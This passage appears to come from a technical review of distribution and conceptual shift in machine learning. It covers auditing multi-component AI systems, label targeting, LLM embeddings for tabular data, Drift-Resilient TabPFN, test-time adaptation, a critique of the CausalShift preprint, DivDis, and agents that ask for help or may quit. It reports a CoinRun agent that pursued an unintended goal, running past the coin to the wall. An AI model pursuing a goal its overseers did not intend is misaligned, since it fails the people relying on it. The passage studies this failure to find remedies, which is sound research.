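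No one has yet tested the proposal on a real system, and its research agenda calls for simulations and case studies. It requires records of every step from raw data to decision, which many companies lack, and somebody has to keep the map up to date. Labels would still be needed. In the sepsis case, a map could have traced the extra alerts to sicker patients, but showing whether the alerts had become less accurate would still have required diagnoses.

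### Audits that stop at one model

The map also works best when one organisation can inspect the whole system. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) consider systems split between firms, where one may supply a language model, another may host it, and a third may add instructions, filters and a database. They argue that audits of the model alone miss effects that build up between these parts. Their "cascade" is broader than a cascading shift, because it covers any cumulative interaction between components, even if no distribution has changed.

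In one example, an employee tells a company's mental-health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service classifies all this as a crisis, and the language model replies accordingly. The employee's passing stress leads to a formal report.

Each part could pass its own audit. Suppose the outside service wrongly reports a crisis for 2% of ordinary messages when auditors test it on single messages, but for 10% when the database has added stressful context. With 10,000 ordinary messages a month, false reports would rise from 200 to 1,000. The audit's 2% figure would be correct for the inputs the auditors used, but the context added by the database would have created a covariate shift.

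Neumann and Singh's example is hypothetical, and they report no measurements of how often such failures occur. The stereo-camera experiment in *Fixes That Fail* gives their argument some support, because an upstream model that did better on its own test made car detection worse.

Auditors could test the complete chatbot, which might well reveal the false reports. Neumann and Singh accept that such tests can detect some of these effects, but they object that auditors often can't tell from the results which component caused a failure or which firm should fix it. Testing every arrangement is also impractical, because ten optional components can be switched on or off in 1,024 combinations, and AI agents may choose their tools while they work.

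Neumann and Singh want methods that record how data change at each point where components meet. These methods would require firms to reveal more about their systems, and publishing a chatbot's safety instructions could help attackers get around them. Neumann and Singh therefore suggest controlled disclosure.

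## Trials of methods against conceptual shift

If the right answers have changed, repairing a model takes information that the source data lack, and methods differ mainly in where they get it. *What Language Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) groups methods for tabular data in a similar way, by whether they draw on patterns learned from other datasets, the training data alone, or outside knowledge. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) uses the training data alone and gave no reliable advantage on the WhyShift benchmark. Other methods add target labels, a missing variable, a record of past changes, or a person who can answer questions.

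### Labels from the cases that changed

Target labels are the most direct evidence of a conceptual shift, but they can be slow and expensive to collect. Liu and colleagues therefore looked for the kinds of input where the right answer had changed most, so that a developer could collect labels there first. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Weight the cases as in DISDE, so that inputs common in both places count most.
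2. With these weights, fit one model to the source labels and another to the target labels.
3. Measure how far the two models' predictions differ for each input, and fit a small decision tree to the differences. Each branch of the tree is a short list of conditions, and the branch with the largest difference describes the region to investigate.

Without the weights, the two models could differ simply because one of them had hardly seen a certain kind of input.

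Liu and colleagues applied this to income prediction, using data on 20,000 people from California and 4,000 from Puerto Rico. The tree picked out college graduates who worked about 35 to 49 hours a week in fields such as management, finance, law and education. Liu and colleagues then added 250 labelled examples from Puerto Rico to the training data, drawn either from this group or at random from the whole population. Across five types of model, the examples from this group raised accuracy more than the random ones. They published the result as a chart without exact figures and called it preliminary.

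A calculation shows why targeting can help. Suppose the repayment rate has changed for only 10% of a bank's applicants, and is now 40% in that group. Of 250 random labels, about 25 come from the group, so the bank's estimate of the group's repayment rate has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 25), or about 10 percentage points. If all 250 labels come from the group, the standard error is about 3 points.

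However, the second step already needs target labels, and a developer with labels for 4,000 Puerto Ricans could train on all of them instead of choosing 250. The trial shows which labels are most valuable, but not how many a developer would need to find the region.

Target labels can also help without being used for training. When Liu and colleagues used them to choose each method's settings for Puerto Rico, both DRO and the tree ensembles did substantially better than with settings chosen using source data.

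### A missing column

The region also suggested a cause. Its occupations depend heavily on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish. The Census Bureau had recorded English proficiency, but the benchmark's table left it out. When Liu and colleagues added it, XGBoost's drop in accuracy between California and Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, and target accuracy rose for all 22 methods. (The accuracies on their chart imply a fall from 9.6 points to 1.8, which is much the same.)

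This is the hidden-variable remedy from the theory. It probably worked because California also has many residents with limited English, so a model could learn there how the column relates to the label. The model needed no Puerto Rican labels for training, although Liu and colleagues had used such labels to find the region that led them to the column.

Even so, predicting a low income for everyone in Puerto Rico would have been more accurate. The column did not help in South Dakota, which shows that a variable that helps with one target may be useless for another.

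### Language-model embeddings

Adding a missing column can help only if someone thinks of it. Zeng and colleagues instead tried to get background knowledge from a language model. They turned each row of a census table into text, with a short sentence for each column, and added a description of the task. An existing language model converted this text into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents the text's meaning. They then trained a small neural network on data from 20,000 people in the source state to predict the label from the embedding.

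Next, they fine-tuned the small network (trained it further) on 32 labelled people from the target state. They used another 32 to choose settings such as the learning rate, so the method needs 64 target labels in total.

A developer may have to label more people than the method uses, because half of the people used for choosing settings had to have a positive label. In the Puerto Rican data, only about 11% of people earn more than $50,000, so a developer would have to label roughly 150 people at random to find 16 who do.

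The table shows how often the embedding network beat methods that used the original columns, including tree ensembles and DRO. It includes only pairs of states in which the best method led by more than one point.

| Task | Wins without fine-tuning | Wins after fine-tuning on 32 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Same address as a year ago | 78% | 86% |
| Public health insurance | 45% | 56% |

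Fine-tuning helped more when the Y|X shift was stronger. On the insurance task, it raised the F1 score, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, by 1.2 points on average over all 2,550 pairs. Over the 500 pairs with the strongest Y|X shifts, it raised the score by 5.4 points and put the network 2.2 points ahead of XGBoost. Before fine-tuning, the network had done worse on these pairs with the embeddings than with the original columns.

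The comparison with XGBoost isn't quite fair, because XGBoost used 32 target labels to choose its settings but did not get the other 32 used for fine-tuning. Zeng and colleagues also ran a better-matched test of two versions of the embedding network, each with 64 labels. Using half of the labels for fine-tuning, rather than all of them to choose settings, gave clearly better results on the address and insurance tasks but only marginally better results on income.

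Zeng and colleagues conjecture that embeddings reduce the joint error in the domain-adaptation bound. If so, they can only do it by making a good rule easier for the small network to learn. They can't remove a contradiction between source and target labels, because two people with identical rows get the same embedding even if they live in different states and have different incomes. That limit may be why the target labels still mattered.

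A description of each state could supply some of the missing information. Zeng and colleagues tried adding an embedding of Wikipedia's text about the state's economy. With fine-tuning, this raised the average insurance score by another 1.4 points but lowered the address score. One likely reason for the mixed results is that the network trained on a single state, so it received the same description with every row and could not learn how a different economy should change its predictions.

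### Extrapolating from past changes

A developer with several years of data may be able to predict how the right answers will change. Suppose the repayment rate among a bank's high earners was 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% in four successive years. A model trained on all four years would estimate 75%, and one trained on only the last year would estimate 60%, so both would approve these applicants. If the trend continues, the rate will be 40% two years later and the bank should refuse them. But if the rate stays at 60%, a model that extrapolates the trend will refuse applicants the bank should approve.

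Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, trained a network to make such extrapolations. It builds on TabPFN, which takes a whole labelled table as input and predicts the labels of new rows without any further training. TabPFN learned to do this from millions of artificial tables. Its predictions approximate

P(y | x, D) = Σ_r P(y | x, r) × P(r | D)

where D is the labelled table and r stands for each rule that could have produced it. The prediction is an average over possible rules, with more weight on those that fit the table. The artificial tables determine which rules the network considers likely before it sees any real data.

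Ordinary TabPFN was trained on tables whose rules stayed fixed. For the new version, Helli and colleagues generated each table from a structural causal model in which a few links changed over time. A second random model set the strength of those links based on the date, so the changes were often related. The label and input columns came from random places in the causal graph, so the tables contained covariate, label and Y|X shifts. The network trained on about 31 million of these tables.

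When making predictions, the network also receives the date of each row. On one artificial dataset, it received labeled cases from periods 0 to 3 and classified cases from periods 4 to 6. It moved the boundary between the classes in the right direction, and its confidence fell for later periods, while ordinary TabPFN mostly kept the old boundary.

The main tests compared it with ordinary TabPFN, XGBoost and other standard methods on data from later periods:

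| Test data | Measure | Drift-Resilient TabPFN | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 synthetic datasets | Accuracy | 75.4% | 66.5% |
| 8 synthetic datasets | AUROC | 0.844 | 0.749 |
| 10 real datasets | Accuracy | 73.6% | 71.2% |
| 10 real datasets | AUROC | 0.822 | 0.820 |

The paper's abstract reports a combined rise in AUROC from 0.786 to 0.832, almost all of which comes from the synthetic data. On real data, the AUROC difference of 0.002 is well within the margin of error, although accuracy improved by 2.4 points. The model's confidence was also closer to its accuracy. Helli and colleagues suggest that the synthetic shifts were stronger and that real changes are harder to extrapolate. A sudden event such as the COVID-19 pandemic may have no earlier trend to extrapolate.

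Two years later, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested the model on 14 datasets. The drift-resilient version lowered performance on shifted data by 1.4 percentage points on average, and by 2.2 points on the datasets where the shift did harm. However, the shifts were mostly covariate shifts and changes of domain, including several image datasets, and the model was designed to use dates. The results are a good reason not to treat the model as a general remedy, but they are weak evidence about gradual drift.

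Ordinary tabular foundation models have no special protection against shift either. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine of them on three TableShift tasks, not including the drift-resilient version. They conclude that all nine got worse under shift, with AUROC falling by 0.003 to 0.060, although they also mention that some models improved slightly on some datasets. In *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, XGBoost beat TabPFN v2 under both concept and covariate shift, with a larger lead under concept shift.

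### Adapting without target labels

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model during use, with only the unlabelled inputs that it meets. *CausalShift* (2026), a preprint that has not been through peer review, includes a version called TENT. TENT adjusts the layers that rescale a network's internal signals so as to make the predictions on each new batch more confident. Formally, it reduces their entropy,

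−Σ_y p(y) log p(y)

where p(y) is the probability that the model gives to label y. The entropy is high when the model is undecided and zero when it is certain. If a new scanner makes every tissue slide darker, for example, rescaling can cancel much of the change, and the model can use what it already knows about tumours.

Entropy minimization can't help in the same way when the correct answer for an input changes. Suppose a spam filter has a new user who considers newsletters spam. The filter initially gives an 80% probability that she wants one, and adaptation might raise this to 95%. Entropy falls from 0.50 to 0.20, which counts as success by the method's own measure, but the filter is now more confident in a wrong prediction. The method would have made the same adjustment for a user who likes newsletters.

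Label shift is an exception, provided the developer knows that nothing else has changed. In the original loan example, high earners made up 82% of applicants who repaid and 11% of those who defaulted. If these shares stay the same and high earners fall to 32% of all applicants, the new repayment rate π must satisfy

0.82π + 0.11(1 − π) = 0.32

which gives a rate of about 30% before any loan falls due. CausalShift includes a method based on this calculation. But if the shift is really a covariate shift, the true repayment rate is 42%.

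When a model can't adapt, an alarm may at least warn its users. *When to Trust a PFN* proposes one for TabPFN and similar models. The alarm briefly retrains the last part of the network to stay correct on some labelled source cases while contradicting its earlier predictions on a new batch. These aims conflict if the new batch resembles the source. If the network can easily do both, the new inputs are probably unfamiliar, and the alarm goes off.

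The developer first repeats this on batches of source data to learn what is normal. With 99 such trials and a 5% threshold, the chance of a false alarm on source-like data is at most 5% + 1/100 = 6%. This guarantee holds only if the settings are fixed in advance, but in the paper's main comparison the researchers chose the learning rate using known shifted data. The alarm also uses only inputs, so it can't detect a pure Y|X shift.

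### What CausalShift's gains amount to

CausalShift tries to diagnose a shift and then choose a suitable remedy. It first tests which part of the joint distribution has changed, and then divides the loss between covariate and concept shift. Depending on the result and on how much the developer knows about causes, it reweights the source data, looks for stable features or applies another method. The preprint reports these results, all with simple linear classifiers:

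| Test | Target accuracy, ordinary training | Target accuracy, CausalShift | Source-target gap, ordinary training | Source-target gap, CausalShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 71.5% | 67.6% | 26.7 | 6.8 |
| Coloured digits | 12.0% | 50.0% | 72.6 | 0.1 |
| Tumour slides from a new hospital | 79.9% | 80.5% | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| Census tasks in new states | 72.2% | 72.2% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The preprint emphasises the smaller gaps, especially the reduction of 72.5 points on the coloured digits. In that test, the model must sort digits into two classes, and colour is a spurious cue that usually matches the class in the source and usually contradicts it in the target. CausalShift's 50% is what random guessing would achieve on two equally common classes, and its gap of 0.1 means that it did about the same on the source. It seems to have stopped using colour without learning to use shape.

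The preprint calls 50% the upper limit for a linear classifier on these pixels. This is hard to believe, since such classifiers can recognise ordinary handwritten digits far more accurately. A developer with a few target labels could also use a much simpler remedy: reversing all the ordinary model's answers would raise its accuracy from 12% to 88%.

On the synthetic data, the gap between source and target accuracy shrank because source accuracy fell from about 98% to 74%. Target accuracy also fell by 4 points, so ordinary training was better on both source and target data. The preprint's "robustness bound" has the same weakness, because in the experiments it is the gap under ordinary training divided by the gap under the new method. Its value of 3.93 does not show that the method could withstand a shift nearly four times as strong.

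The diagnosis was also unreliable. The synthetic data came in three versions, with a covariate shift, a concept shift and a mixture of the two, and CausalShift identified all three as concept shifts. For the tumour slides, one passage attributes 16 points of the loss to covariate shift and 2.2 to concept shift, but another attributes 18 points to concept shift.

The census tasks involved so little shift that there was almost nothing to correct. CausalShift matched ordinary training on them, which shows that it did no harm there but not that it can handle a conceptual shift. Choosing a remedy after diagnosing the shift is still sensible, but testing for a change in P(Y|X) generally requires target labels, which a developer could also use for retraining.

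### Learning several rules and asking which one is meant

When a concept splits, the training labels fit more than one rule, and choosing between them is a question for a person. A model can prepare for this by learning several rules at once. DivDis, short for "diversify and disambiguate", trains a network with several outputs, each of which must fit the source labels. With two outputs, h₁ and h₂, it minimises

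source error of h₁ + source error of h₂ + w × I(h₁; h₂)

where w sets the strength of the last term. I is the mutual information between the two outputs on unlabelled target data, meaning how much one prediction reveals about the other.

In an example from Franklin and colleagues, every wolf in the source is on snow and every fox is on grass. Suppose the unlabelled pictures show each animal equally often on each background. If both outputs use the background, they always agree, and their mutual information is 1 bit. If one uses the background and the other uses the animal, they agree on half of the pictures, as they would by chance, and their mutual information is zero. Training therefore favours learning both rules.

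As with HappyFaces, a person can then choose between two rules by labelling one picture that the rules classify differently, such as a wolf on grass. With eight rules, three labels can be enough if each one eliminates half of the remaining rules.

The method depends on unlabelled data in which the features don't always occur together. If only 10% of the pictures show an animal on the "wrong" background, the two intended rules still share 0.53 bits of information. The penalty then discourages the pair of rules that the developer wants, and may push one output towards a less sensible feature. If there are no such pictures, the two rules make identical predictions and the method can't distinguish them.

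Concept extrapolation also requires choosing a new meaning, and the primer by Franklin and colleagues reports no experiments on it. A hospital that trained a DivDis model before the first heart transplants would have had almost no cases of a stopped heart without permanent death, or of permanent death without a stopped heart. It might not have recorded brain activity either, in which case none of the learned rules could have used it.

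### Agents that ask for help or stop

An agent may have to act before anyone can tell it which rule applies. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut describes his research group's experiments on agents that notice this and ask for help.

One trial used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. The training rewards had been equally compatible with the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the wall.

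In the new version, the agent could ask for help at any step, and a mentor who knew the goal would play the rest of the level. The researchers compared ways of deciding when to ask, including several standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs. As a baseline, they chose levels at random and had the mentor play them from the start. The more sophisticated detectors did no better than this baseline, perhaps because moving a small coin hardly changes the image the agent sees.

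Two simple rules worked best, though Plaut describes their success as moderate at most. Under the first, the agent asks for help when its preferred action has a low probability. Under the second, it asks at random, with the same small probability on every step. The random rule works because an agent with the wrong goal takes longer, which gives it more chances to ask. If it asks on 1% of steps, it has a 39% chance of having asked within 50 steps and a 99% chance within 500. But the random rule is useful only because reaching the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If the wrong goal were dangerous, help would often come too late.

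The group tested an even simpler method for language-model agents, that of telling the agent it may quit. Twelve models each attempted 144 simulated tasks with software tools, and another language model scored their safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. The table shows the average change in these scores from the usual prompt.

| Instruction | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may quit | +0.17 | −0.01 |
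| The agent must quit in four stated situations, such as when it can't rule out harm | +0.40 | −0.03 |

This is a large gain in safety for a very small loss of helpfulness, and any user could add the instruction. But the detailed version also tells the agent to think about harm. Plaut acknowledges that the experiment didn't test a prompt that asks for care without mentioning quitting, so the option to quit may not be what made the agents safer. The experiment also didn't vary whether a task involved a distribution shift. It supports quitting as a response to recognised risk, but not as a way to detect that the right answer has changed.

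The group also proved that, under certain conditions, an agent can learn from a mentor even when some mistakes are irreparable. The agent asks for help in situations that differ too much from those it has experienced. Over time, the rate at which it asks and the average gap between its performance and the mentor's both approach zero. The proof assumes that the agent can measure how similar two situations are, and that what it learned in one situation is a good guide to action in similar ones.

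A pure Y|X shift breaks the second assumption. The spam filter cannot distinguish the new user's newsletters from ones it has handled thousands of times, so an agent that followed this rule would not ask her about them.
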